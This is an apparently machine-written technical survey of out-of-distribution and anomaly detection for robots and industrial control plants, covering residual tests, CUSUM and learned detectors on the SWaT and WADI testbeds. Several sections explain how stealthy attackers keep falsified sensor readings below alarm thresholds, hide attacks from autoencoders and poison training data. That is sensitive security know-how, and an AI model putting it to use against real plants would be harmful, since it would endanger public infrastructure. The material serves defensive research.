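# Detecting out-of-distribution states in robots, cyber-physical systems and learned security agents

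## What counts as an out-of-distribution state

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising, while a system is running, that conditions are unlike those that produced its training data. Conditions that match the training data are in-distribution. The problem is most pressing in cyber-physical systems, where computers sense and control a physical process such as a car, a robot or a water plant. Engineers increasingly use learned components, usually neural networks, for part of the work in these systems. A network may detect obstacles in a camera image, or it may be the whole policy, the rule that maps observations to actions.

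A learned component returns an answer even when its input is unlike anything in its training data. For example, a network given an unfamiliar image still outputs an object label or a motor command in the usual format, often with high confidence. Its failures therefore go unnoticed unless a separate monitor checks for them.

*RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) measured such failures in a simulated household robot, whose policy takes camera images and a written instruction and returns movements. The test used 80 matched pairs of episodes (complete runs of a task), with a disturbance added to one episode in each pair. The policy succeeded in 59 of the 80 undisturbed episodes. With mild blur, it still succeeded in 37 of those 59 cases, with medium blur in 15, and with the strongest blur in none. The strongest lighting change had much less effect. The policy still succeeded in 49 of the 59 cases and also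 in 8 where it had failed in normal light, so total successes fell only from 59 to 57.

In an industrial plant, an out-of-distribution state may be hard to see in a model's inputs. In *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied soft sensors, which are learned models that estimate a quantity the plant cannot measure continuously. Their test environment came from a 50-metre thickener in Nanjing, China, a tank in which mining waste settles so that water can be removed. The soft sensor estimates the concentration of the sludge leaving the bottom from five inputs, including feed flow and two pressures. The models were trained only on normal operation. On a fresh normal run, one recurrent network had an average error of 0.027 in the paper's units. Under faults such as failed chemical dosing or altered slurry, which barely show in the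 five inputs, its error rose to 22.957, about 850 times as large. Six other model types did about as badly.

A detector can also miss the condition it was added to catch. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a case summary by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, concerns Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system, which included software meant to detect when the cameras could no longer see properly. NHTSA identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software either missed common conditions that impaired visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents. The investigation is still open, and NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

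### Three kinds of shift

Write x for an input and y for the correct output. Training data come from a joint distribution that factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

The standard kinds of distribution shift correspond to changes in different factors. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) illustrates them mostly with a delivery drone.

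- **Covariate shift** changes p(x) and leaves p(y | x) alone. The drone's vision model learned from daytime images and now flies at night. A tree is still a tree, but it looks different.
- **Label shift** changes p(y) and leaves p(x | y) alone. A pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians. Each image looks ordinary and only the mix has changed, so a test on single images has nothing to find.
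- **Concept shift** changes p(y | x): the same input now calls for a different output. As the drone's motors wear out, a learned model of how it responds to commands becomes dangerously inaccurate.

Researchers use these terms differently. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call a change a concept shift only if p(x) stays fixed, and treat the appearance of a new class of object as label shift. Sinha and colleagues use "concept shift" more loosely, for any fundamental change in the process that generates the data.

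Under the strict definition, a concept shift does not change the distribution of the inputs, so no score based on x alone can detect it. The thickener's hidden faults come close to this case. Detecting them requires further evidence, such as the true value of y once it is available. In a process plant, fresh sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining can take hours or days.

Conversely, a shift can be obvious in the inputs and do little damage, depending on the model. One such shift in the thickener, a sustained high or low load, raised the error of one tree-based model only from 0.047 to 0.059. It raised the error of a support-vector model, an older kind of learned predictor, from 0.188 to 11.183.

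### The limits of one model

Sinha and colleagues describe two views of the problem. One compares the training distribution with the test distribution, and it suits statements about averages, such as a model's expected loss across many flights. The other, which they call functional uncertainty, concerns where one particular model is competent. A model can leave its domain of competence even when the two distributions are identical, because a finite training set represents rare inputs poorly. The measure of competence can be generic, such as prediction error, or specific to the robot's task, such as how well the drone lands.

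An experiment on aircraft landing shows roughly how far the two views differ. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the runway in synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in the training set. By a strict criterion, it erred on about 20% of them. The researchers then screened the test images with two monitors. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the intended approach, and the other compared the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images. Errors on images that both monitors accepted made up 12.7% of the test set, well over half of all errors. The image monitor was deliberately simple, and a better one would have caught more, but many of the failures happened on images with nothing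 obviously unusual about them.

The check on position and attitude concerns the system's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is supposed to work, rather than its training data. Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector for a car sold in Europe to distinguish three situations that people tend to lump together. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it but appears in only a few training images. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that the data do cover, because of how its developers set up the training.

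The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The system should not operate outside the domain, and a simple rule on position or weather may be enough to detect when it has left. Inside the domain, the developers promised that the system would work, so a gap in the data is their fault and they have to collect more. Training data can also fall outside the domain. Dario and colleagues found that only about 64% of the images in their original training set met the stated limits on the landing approach, and they discarded the rest. If they had kept those images, an aircraft could have been well outside its permitted approach while its camera images were still in-distribution.

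### Why a control loop is different

Much of the research on OOD detection began with image classifiers, whose test images don't depend on each other or on the classifier's outputs. A robot's inputs, however, depend partly on what it has just done. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) argue in *OOD-RL-Bench* that detection for reinforcement learning (training a policy by trial, error and reward) needs its own tests mainly because every action alters the next state, so the policy helps generate its own future inputs. A small error can put the robot in a state the training data doesn't cover, where it makes larger errors. The robot can also cause a shift on its own. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that flew slowly and cautiously while learning models of how others react to it, then relies on those models when it flies aggressively.

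Whether a policy can handle a changed scene also depends on when the change happened, which a description of the current image alone would miss. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) changed the scene while robot policies were running. One policy, X-VLA, succeeded in 68.2% of 1,000 cases when the camera was not moved. It succeeded in 36.0% with a reduced camera shift present from the first image, and in 51.7% when the same shift came partway through, since it could make progress before the change. A later change was not always easier to handle. In 84 instances across three policies, the policy succeeded with the original view and with a view changed from the start, but failed when the view changed midway.

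Errors in a loop are also correlated in time. A perception network trains on shuffled images from many trips in all weathers, but a car may drive through fog for an entire trip. Sinha and colleagues sort the resulting problems by timescale. In real time, the system must predict whether the current input will lead to a bad decision. Over an episode, it must distinguish sporadic, tolerable errors from those persistent enough to cause a failure. Over the data lifecycle, engineers must decide which recorded data to store and label as they retrain and redeploy the system.

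Anomalies also differ in where in the loop the change occurs. A sensor anomaly changes what the system observes while the world behaves as before. For example, a smudge on the lens produces a run of similar errors instead of scattered ones. A dynamics anomaly changes how states follow from actions, as when a motor weakens or friction drops. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that a hailstorm causes both at once for a self-driving car, by obscuring the cameras and making the road slippery.

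Researchers use the terms inconsistently. Nasvytis and colleagues call a change in dynamics a "semantic" anomaly, and they describe earlier work that used "out-of-distribution" only for such changes. In image recognition, a semantic shift means new classes of object. In robotics, it is more useful to define a semantic anomaly as a combination of familiar things whose meaning misleads the robot. For example, a pan on a sofa could be a semantic anomaly for a robot that has learned to recognise pans partly by the kitchen around them.

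### The parts of a detector

Detectors of very different kinds share the same three parts. The first is a signal, such as a camera image, a set of pressure readings, or a transition (a state, the action taken in it and the next state). The second is a function that computes an anomaly score from the signal. The score is higher the less the signal resembles normal data. The third is a threshold, and the detector flags signals that score above it. Engineers usually set the threshold using normal data held back from training. Conformal calibration sets it in a way that bounds the false alarm rate, provided that new normal data come from the same source.

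The next part is a rule for deciding over time when to raise an alarm. The simplest rule raises one whenever a single score passes the threshold. Others wait for several high scores in a row, or add up small deviations until the total passes a limit, as the cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) does. The last part is the response. A robot cannot decline to answer as a classifier can. The drone has to land or carry on in a reduced mode, and landing on a busy road is also dangerous.

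Several numbers describe how well all this works:

- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, and the **detection rate** is the share of abnormal ones that do. Lowering the threshold raises both.
- **AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- The **false-alarm rate at 95% detection** fixes the threshold at the point where the detector catches 95% of abnormal cases and reports the cost.
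- **Detection delay** is the time from the start of the abnormal condition to the first alarm. Mittag and colleagues record a complete miss as an alarm at the last step of the episode, so their average delay mixes slow detections with failures to detect.

AUROC is usually the main metric reported, and it is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. For the same reason, as Nasvytis and colleagues observe, it gives no rule for when to raise an alarm. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a detector's requirement as a false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, which a developer can be held to.

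A false-alarm rate also needs a unit. If a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate per frame and the camera delivers 10 frames a second, it will raise 1,800 false alarms over the 36,000 frames in an hour, or one every two seconds on average. Getting down to one an hour would require a rate per frame below 0.003%. Waiting for three alarms in a row helps less than it would if frames were independent, in which case three false alarms in a row would occur 0.05³ × 36,000 = 4.5 times an hour. In practice, low sun that raises the score on one frame will raise it on the next thirty as well. Waiting also delays detection by a tenth of a second for each further frame, during which a vehicle moving at 30 metres a second travels three metres. Nasvytis and colleagues avoid the problem of units by setting their CUSUM threshold per episode, aiming for an alarm in 1% of normal episodes.

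### Every shift, or only the harmful ones

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag any departure from the training data or only changes that worsen the system's performance on its task. The second approach is called task-driven detection.

A detector should be selective about which changes it flags. Across six policies in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), changes of lighting did little harm, while changes to the camera view or to the robot itself lowered average success to 58.26% and 60.35% respectively. A detector that treats all these changes alike will stop a robot that was working well. In the landing experiment, the runway network was still right on about 71% of images in the heaviest artificial fog, but the image monitor rejected nearly all of these along with the ones the network got wrong.

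Dario and colleagues defend such caution by arguing that corrupted images are rare in practice, so needless rejections are too. The argument has some merit, particularly as nobody can measure in advance how a model will perform in unforeseen conditions. But it depends on that rarity, and in many plants departures from the usual pattern are routine. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) describes such departures, none of them faults, at a working water-treatment plant where operators clean the sensors by hand, maintenance starts at 4:30 every morning, and each change of mode transforms the data.

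It is also doubtful that the common detectors achieve the broader aim. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many of them measure a classifier's uncertainty, or an input's distance from the training data in the network's internal features, and wrongly equate either one with being out-of-distribution. An ambiguous picture of a familiar object, for example, can make a classifier uncertain without any distribution shift.

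One difficulty specific to task-driven detection is that harm depends on more than the input. For Sinha and colleagues' drone, failing to detect an unfamiliar bird far away matters less than failing to detect a nearby tree, though the network makes the same kind of mistake in both cases. To distinguish the two, a detector needs information about what the drone is about to do, and someone must define in advance what counts as doing it badly.

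## Comparing a plant's sensor readings with a model of the process

The oldest detectors need no definition of harm. They use a model of the physical process to predict a plant's next sensor readings, and they raise an alarm when the actual readings differ too much from the prediction. Engineers have worked on such tests for about half a century to find faults, and security researchers later adopted them to find attacks. An operator who sees the alarm may not know at first whether a fault or an attack caused it. Both can do great damage. Abshari and Sridhar (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, note that software errors, with no attacker involved, triggered the 2003 Northeast blackout in North America, which affected 50 million people.

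### From a water tank to a residual

Ahmed and Zhou (2020), in *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security*, explain the method with a tank at the start of a water-treatment plant. A motorised valve lets water in, a pump takes it out, and a sensor measures the level. The level h changes at the rate

dh/dt = (Q_in − Q_out) / A

where Q_in and Q_out are the flows in and out and A is the tank's cross-sectional area. Suppose the area is 2 square metres, 10 litres flow in each second and 6 flow out. The level should then rise by 2 millimetres a second. The detector receives the commands that the controller sends to the valve and the pump, so it can calculate the next level in advance. The residual is the difference between the measured level and the predicted one.

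If the valve is open and the level stays flat, the residual grows. The valve may be stuck, which would be a dynamics anomaly, or the sensor may be broken or someone may be falsifying its readings, which would be a sensor anomaly. The size of the residual doesn't show which kind of anomaly it is.

In a real plant both the process and the sensors are noisy, so engineers add a state estimator, usually a Kalman filter, which combines the model's prediction with the latest readings. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, give the standard version for a linear process:

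r(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k)

x̂(k+1) = F x̂(k) + G u(k) + L r(k)

Here x̂ is the estimated state, u the commands and y the sensor readings. F describes how the state evolves by itself, G how the commands change it, and C what the sensors should read in a given state. The gain L determines how far the estimate moves when a reading differs from its predicted value. In normal operation the residual r averages zero, and its covariance Σ (how much each sensor's residual varies, and how the residuals vary together) follows from the model.

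The chi-squared test reduces the residuals of all m sensors to one number, z(k) = r(k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r(k), and raises an alarm when z passes a threshold. For a single sensor, z is the residual divided by its standard deviation, squared. If the noise is Gaussian, z follows a chi-squared distribution with an average of m, and this distribution gives the threshold for any false-alarm rate. For one sensor and a rate of 1%, the threshold is 6.63, which corresponds to a residual of about 2.6 standard deviations.

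At one reading a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Reducing that to one a day requires raising the threshold to about 4.4 standard deviations. A fault that shifts the residual by one standard deviation would then go undetected for about 45 minutes on average, because hardly any single reading would exceed the threshold.

### Adding up small deviations

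The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, carries evidence over from one reading to the next. With a well-chosen setting and the same false-alarm rate of one a day, it would find that shift within a minute or two. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais (2019), in *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems*, write it as

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + r(k) − δ)

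where S starts at zero and r(k) now stands for the size of the residual, whatever its direction. When S exceeds the threshold, the alarm sounds and S starts again from zero.

The test subtracts the constant δ at every step. This constant has to be larger than the usual residual, because otherwise S would climb during normal operation until it set off a false alarm. The threshold determines how much excess must build up before the alarm sounds. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection.

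Suppose the residual is normally 1, δ is 1.5 and the threshold is 5. In normal operation each step adds 1 and subtracts 1.5, so S stays at zero. If a fault raises the residual to 2.5, S grows by 1 at every step and exceeds the threshold on the sixth, triggering the alarm. A sudden residual of 7 would trigger it immediately. But a residual that stays at 1.5, 50% above normal, never triggers the alarm because it adds nothing to S.

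With δ lowered to 1.2, the test would detect the residual of 1.5 on the seventeenth step and the residual of 2.5 on the fourth. But less noise would then push S upwards in normal operation, so the threshold may need to be higher.

Murguia and Ruths show how to choose the allowance and the threshold without trial and error when z is the input. The allowance must exceed m, the number of sensors, because z averages m in normal operation. For the threshold, they divide the range of S into narrow bands, compute the probability of moving from each band to every other, and use these probabilities to calculate the average number of steps before a false alarm. They then adjust the threshold until that average is what the operator wants. The calculation assumes the model is right. An allowance just above m makes the test sensitive to small faults, but equally sensitive to small errors in the model.

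Chamanbaz and colleagues set their threshold by simulation. Unusually, their detector takes its prediction from the controller, which plans several steps ahead, and compares each reading with what the controller had planned for that moment. This requires the controller to stay close to its earlier plans. Tightening that requirement reduces the number of anomalies the detector misses but makes the controller less effective at controlling the plant.

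### Attacks that stay below the threshold

Unlike a fault, an attacker may adapt to the test. Someone who knows the model and the threshold can keep the false readings close enough to the true ones to avoid an alarm, as with the residual held at 1.5. Ahmed and Zhou note that in theory such a stealthy attack exists for any detector based on a threshold. The estimator makes detection harder because it follows the readings, so if false readings drift slowly, the estimate drifts with them and the residual stays small. Bonczek and Bezzo (2020), in *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks*, cite a demonstration in which researchers used false GPS signals to lead a yacht gradually off its route.

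Since no threshold can exclude these attacks, Murguia and Ruths calculated how much harm they can do. They assumed the worst case, an attacker with perfect knowledge who controls every sensor. With the chi-squared test, if the process is stable without control, the attacker can cause only a limited error in the state estimate. That limit grows with the square root of the threshold, so an operator who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms also lets an attacker cause a larger error. If the process is unstable without control, the error can grow without limit and never trigger an alarm.

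Over time, CUSUM limits the sum of the residuals more tightly than a test on single readings does. In the example above, the residuals over 100 steps can add up to at most 155 without an alarm, compared with 100 in normal operation. A test on single readings with a threshold of 4 would allow a total of 400.

This comparison assumes that some of the detector's information is genuine. Chamanbaz and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter commands and readings at the same time, because an attacker who could do so and had a model of the plant would remain hidden. False data from even one sensor can do harm if nobody detects it. In their simulation of two connected tanks, false data from a single level sensor made the controller overfill both.

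A detector can also check whether the residuals still look random. Bonczek and Bezzo's detector, CUSIGN, records only whether z is above or below its usual median, not how large it is. In normal operation, this is like tossing a fair coin. A counter goes up by one for each value above the median and down by one for each value below, but never below zero, and the detector records an event when the counter reaches 2. A second counter does the same in the other direction. In normal operation, each counter should produce an event on one step in six. The alarm sounds if the running rate of events leaves the range from about 0.10 to 0.23.

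The researchers tried this on a simulated ground vehicle driving around a square. They falsified its speed readings in two ways, with a constant offset and with an alternating pattern, both small enough to leave CUSUM's alarm rate unchanged. CUSIGN detected both. However, an attacker could make large changes that keep the signs random, so Bonczek and Bezzo recommend also running CUSUM to limit the size of those changes. Fewer attacks can stay hidden from the two tests together, but the simulation didn't include an attacker trying to evade both.

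Another approach is to disturb the plant on purpose. In physical watermarking, the controller adds a small random signal to its commands, and the detector checks that the readings respond to it. This helps against an attacker who replays recordings of normal operation, as the Stuxnet malware did at Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities, because old recordings cannot contain the response to a new signal. However, the added signal makes the plant run slightly worse all the time, even when there is no attack. Ahmed and Zhou think this drawback outweighs the benefit for critical plants, and they prefer methods that only observe the plant.

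One method uses each sensor's noise as a fingerprint. Small manufacturing differences give sensors of the same model slightly different noise that is hard to imitate. On sensors in working test plants for water treatment and distribution, a classifier identified the right sensor 90% to 97% of the time. The method needs a batch of readings before it can decide, so CUSUM may react faster to an abrupt change. Fingerprinting also cannot detect false commands to valves or pumps.

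### Learning what normal operation looks like

Writing an equation for one tank is easy, but Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) argue in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* that modeling a whole plant takes a great deal of time and a deep understanding of how engineers built the system. They add that the resulting model is hard to transfer to another plant.

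Physical equations also leave out the control logic. If an attacker reprograms a controller to open a valve at the wrong moment, the tank still fills as the equations predict and the residual stays near zero. A model fitted to recordings of normal operation can detect the mistimed opening because it also reflects when the valve usually opens.

The simplest learned model is principal component analysis (PCA). In normal operation, the readings of two flow meters on the same pipe rise and fall together, so plotting one against the other gives points close to a line. If one meter reads high and the other low, the point is far from the line, even if each reading is within its usual range. PCA applies this idea to dozens of sensors. It subtracts each sensor's average, finds the few directions along which normal data vary most, and projects each new set of readings onto them. The residual is the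 distance between the set of readings and its projection.

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. If it has no nonlinear parts and minimises the squared error, it is equivalent to PCA. Recurrent and convolutional networks instead take a window of recent readings and predict the next one. Graph networks learn which sensors depend on each other and use those links in their predictions. A related approach for robots and software agents learns how each action changes the state. In all of these, the residual is used as before. *Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a common last step, which is to rescale each sensor's error by its usual size and take the largest as the anomaly score.

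Kravchik and Shabtai also tried their networks on the frequencies in the signals instead of the raw readings. Slow attacks, which the usual methods tend to miss, stand out in the frequencies, but short attacks are harder to see.

### Results on two water testbeds

Researchers can rarely test such detectors on working plants. A trial attack could damage equipment, and companies are reluctant to publish data that might expose their weaknesses (Conti, Donadel and Turrin, 2021, *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research*). Most work therefore relies on small purpose-built plants, and the two best known are at the Singapore University of Technology and Design.

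SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a scaled-down treatment plant with six stages. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes the SWaT dataset as 51 signals recorded over 11 days, seven of normal operation and four with attacks. WADI (Water Distribution) has three stages, with elevated tanks that supply consumer tanks following a preset demand pattern. Its dataset covers 14 normal days and two with attacks. The same paper reports 127 signals in WADI, while *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) reports 123. SWaT can be connected to WADI to supply it with treated water.

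Early results on SWaT favoured small models. Kravchik and Shabtai (2018), in *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that small convolutional networks did better than larger recurrent ones, and their method detected 31 of the 36 attacks. In 2019 they reported that PCA could also score highly in many settings if they prepared the data and chose the sensors well.

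Larger networks later brought little or no improvement. In 2024, Sarfraz and colleagues found that PCA and other basic methods did as well as recent deep detectors or better. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports an AUROC of about 0.92 on SWaT for PCA, an autoencoder and a convolutional network. On WADI, PCA reaches 0.85, the autoencoder 0.78 and the convolutional network 0.87. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) reports that ordinary linear regression on past readings consistently beat recent deep detectors across a wide range of datasets, with much less computation.

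Sarfraz and colleagues helped explain this by fitting linear models to imitate trained deep detectors. The imitations performed about as well as the originals, so the deep networks had learned little more than a roughly linear boundary between attacks and normal operation. Such a boundary is probably enough because the plant's pumps, valves and flows repeat the same cycles and move together. Normal readings therefore fill only a small, nearly flat part of the space of possible readings, and many of the attacks push the readings out of it. Deep models could outperform linear ones on a plant with more varied operation than SWaT, or against attacks that preserve the usual relationships between readings.

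WADI contains some attacks of that more difficult kind. Three of its 15 attack segments are stealthy and change the readings by less than one standard deviation of the normal noise. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tested a statistical detector that needs no graphics processor. It measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged moments that belong to an attack) with recall (the share of attack moments that the detector flags). The detector scored 0.832 on SWaT but only 0.615 on WADI, which was still the best WADI score among the methods compared.

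Comparisons across papers need caution, because a common way of counting detections inflates scores on these datasets.

### Concealment and contaminated training data

Learned models are also vulnerable to stealthy attacks. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) showed that an attacker who can alter some of the readings can hide an attack from detectors such as autoencoders. In one test on WADI data, recall fell from 0.68 to 0.12. They also demonstrated this in real time on a physical testbed.

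In Kravchik and Shabtai's more hopeful tests, an attacker with full knowledge of the detection network could evade it only by giving up the intended physical effect. The results may differ because in Erba and colleagues' setting the process is already disturbed, and the attacker falsifies only the data that reach the detector. If so, Kravchik and Shabtai's conclusion would hold only where the detector gets untampered readings. Authenticating the sensor signals would help ensure this, but many plants run old devices that don't support it.

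An attacker or a careless engineer can also corrupt the detector before it is in use. These models learn from recordings that are supposed to contain only normal operation, but a mislabelled file can add an attack to them. In August 2026, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues measured the effect on 11 detectors with SWaT data in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. They contaminated between 1% and 10% of the training set in three ways: adding randomly chosen attack samples, adding the attack samples closest to the average normal reading, or adding noise to some of the normal samples. They used clean data to set the thresholds and to test the detectors. The table lists nine of the 11 detectors and the largest fall in F1 for each across all these conditions.

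| Detector | What it compares a reading with | F1 with clean training data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | Its reconstruction of a 30-step window | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | The density of nearby training points | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | The angles to nearby training points | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Plain autoencoder | Its reconstruction of the reading | 0.867 | 0.302 |
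| Nearest neighbours | The fifth-closest training point | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class support-vector machine | A boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Its projection onto the main directions | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histograms | Each sensor's usual range of values | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate it | 0.733 | 0.000 |

Four of the five detectors that did best on clean data performed far worse when random attack samples made up 1% of the training data. The nearest-neighbour method's score, for example, fell from 0.848 to 0.335. Such methods compare a reading with the few training points closest to it, so a few attack samples are enough to make similar attacks look normal. PCA and histograms summarise the whole training set, and a few bad samples barely change the summary. The added noise had little effect on any detector, though Ozbek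 and colleagues tested only one noise level.

The experiment probably exaggerates the collapse. For most of the detectors, the researchers divided the recording at random, so a training sample may come from the second before a test sample. The attack samples they added to the training data were therefore almost copies of those in the test data. If a recording of an earlier, different attack leaked into the training data, it would do less to hide a new one.

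PCA's robustness also has limits. Ozbek and colleagues did not test samples designed to do as much damage as possible, and they cite earlier work in which deliberate contamination distorted PCA-based detectors. Even with clean training data, PCA missed 31% of the attack samples, compared with 20% for the recurrent autoencoder. It trains faster, however, taking 1.5 seconds to the autoencoder's 140.

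### Where detection fails

A detector can perform badly because its model is poor, its reference for normal behaviour is outdated, or its alarm threshold is badly set. In *Where Does Detection Fail?* (August 2026), Shi, Xiang and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They used the stored residuals of five detectors on three datasets: SWaT, WADI and HAI, the last from a testbed that combines boiler, turbine and water-treatment equipment with a simulation of power generation. For each of the 15 combinations, they estimated the mean and covariance of the residuals in normal training data and scored later residuals by how far they departed from these. Apart from a factor of one half, the score is the chi-squared statistic from the start of this section, applied here to learned models.

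On SWaT, normal operation changed between the training days and the test days. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that only 1% of normal training moments exceeded it. For four of the five detectors, 78% to 80% of normal test moments exceeded the threshold. Two of these four, the graph network GDN and NSIBF, which combines a neural network with a state estimator, still ranked attacks above normal operation fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.814 and 0.836. But an operator would have had to switch both off because of the false alarms. The fifth detector, GeCo, which derives process models automatically from normal recordings, exceeded its threshold on only 1.3% of normal moments.

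Ozbek and colleagues split their data randomly, so the training and test samples came from the same days, and this split could not reveal the problem for most of their detectors.

One remedy is to keep updating the estimate of normal behavior. Shi and colleagues re-estimated the mean and covariance every hour from a 12-hour window that ended an hour earlier, and paused the updates while alarms were frequent. The updates raised the AUROC of three detectors by 0.20 to 0.34 on WADI. They were risky on SWaT because one attack lasts ten hours, and the updates can make it part of the estimate of normal. GeCo's AUROC fell by 0.369, although it had not needed updating.

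They therefore looked for a way to tell when to update the detector without knowing which moments were attacks. They compared the typical score in each hour with the level expected in normal operation. If the score for the whole recording was more than ten times that level, they updated the detector, and if it was less than three times that level, they left it alone. No combination fell in between. Average AUROC was 0.751 without updates, 0.759 when updating everywhere and 0.809 when following this rule. They had chosen the limits of three and ten by looking at GDN, but the rule had a similar advantage in the 12 combinations that did not involve GDN, where it averaged 0.805, compared with 0.759 without updates and 0.747 when updating everywhere.

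A plant could not yet use this check. It needs the whole recording, so it works only after the recording ends. On a set of short chemical batch processes, updating helped in only 5 of the 17 recordings where the check recommended it.

Resetting the detection threshold was sometimes enough. For NSIBF on SWaT, Shi and colleagues reset the threshold using recent scores, without changing the model or the estimate of normal. The false-alarm rate fell from about 80% to 3.3%, and the detector still flagged 71.1% of attack moments. The same change helped GDN much less, leaving it with a false-alarm rate of 10.4% and flagging 16.4% of attack moments. When they updated GDN's estimate of normal, its false-alarm rate was 1.3% and it flagged 35.1% of attack moments.

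More accurate prediction did not reliably improve detection. On HAI, the researchers added a small trainable part to GDN that reduced its prediction error on normal data by 27.3%. Average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, fell from 0.573 to 0.452 when they re-estimated the normal residuals for the improved model, but rose to 0.593 when they kept the original estimate. Good ranking did not guarantee a reliable threshold either. With the original GDN on HAI, a threshold meant to give a false-alarm rate of 0.5% gave 2.19%.

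## Scoring camera and sensor inputs against the training data

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and nobody can write an equation that predicts them the way engineers predict the level of a tank. Camera detectors instead compare each new image with the training images and compute a single anomaly score. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Cai and Koutsoukos made this fast enough for a simulated car. They extended the work and corrected part of it in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (2022). Researchers have since found problems with both the scores and the statistics.

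### Four kinds of score

The most direct score is the distance from a new image to the most similar training images. Computing this distance pixel by pixel took about two seconds per image in Cai and Koutsoukos's test with 8,160 training images, which is far too slow for a camera that delivered an image every 50 milliseconds. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of differences in content, since moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel.

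A detector can instead use a neural network to reduce each image to a short list of features, then measure the distance between a new image's features and those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance also allows for how much each feature normally varies, as the chi-squared test does for residuals. But a network keeps the features that were useful for its training task, so it may discard whatever is new about an unfamiliar image and place the image among the normal ones.

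A detector can also estimate how densely the training data fill each region of the feature space and flag images in sparse regions. However, density can be misleading when there are many features. Suppose there are 100 independent features, each following a standard normal distribution. Typical inputs then lie about 10 units from the average, but the density at the average is about 5 × 10²¹ times higher than it is at that distance. An input whose features were all exactly average would therefore get the best possible score, even though such inputs almost never occur in the training data.

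A third score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. Many detectors use a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder outputs the mean and spread of a distribution for each latent variable, meaning each variable in the VAE's narrow middle layer. The decoder rebuilds the image from values drawn from these distributions. Training reduces the reconstruction error and penalises latent distributions that differ from a standard normal one.

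Deep support vector data description (SVDD) trains a network φ to map normal images as close as possible to a fixed centre c. It then scores an image x by its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x) − c‖², without reconstructing the image. The network must omit bias terms and bounded activation functions, which could let it achieve a perfect training result by mapping every image to the centre. Even then, training uses only normal images, so it doesn't force unfamiliar ones away from the centre.

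### When an autoencoder rebuilds the unfamiliar

Reconstruction scores rely on an autoencoder rebuilding unfamiliar inputs badly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that this can fail even for inputs very far from the training data. The proof starts with PCA. If both flow meters on a pipe suddenly show a thousand times the usual flow, the point still lies on the line of normal readings, so the reconstruction error is zero. The same holds for linear autoencoders, and Bouman and Heskes found similar failures in nonlinear ones. Some networks also rebuilt inputs well when they lay between two groups of normal data.

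*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite failures. In one test, handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s are normal and all other digits are anomalies. A network with ample capacity may learn a range of shapes broad enough to include a 1, and so rebuild it accurately. A network with too little capacity may keep only what the normal digits have in common and rebuild some of them badly, which causes false alarms.

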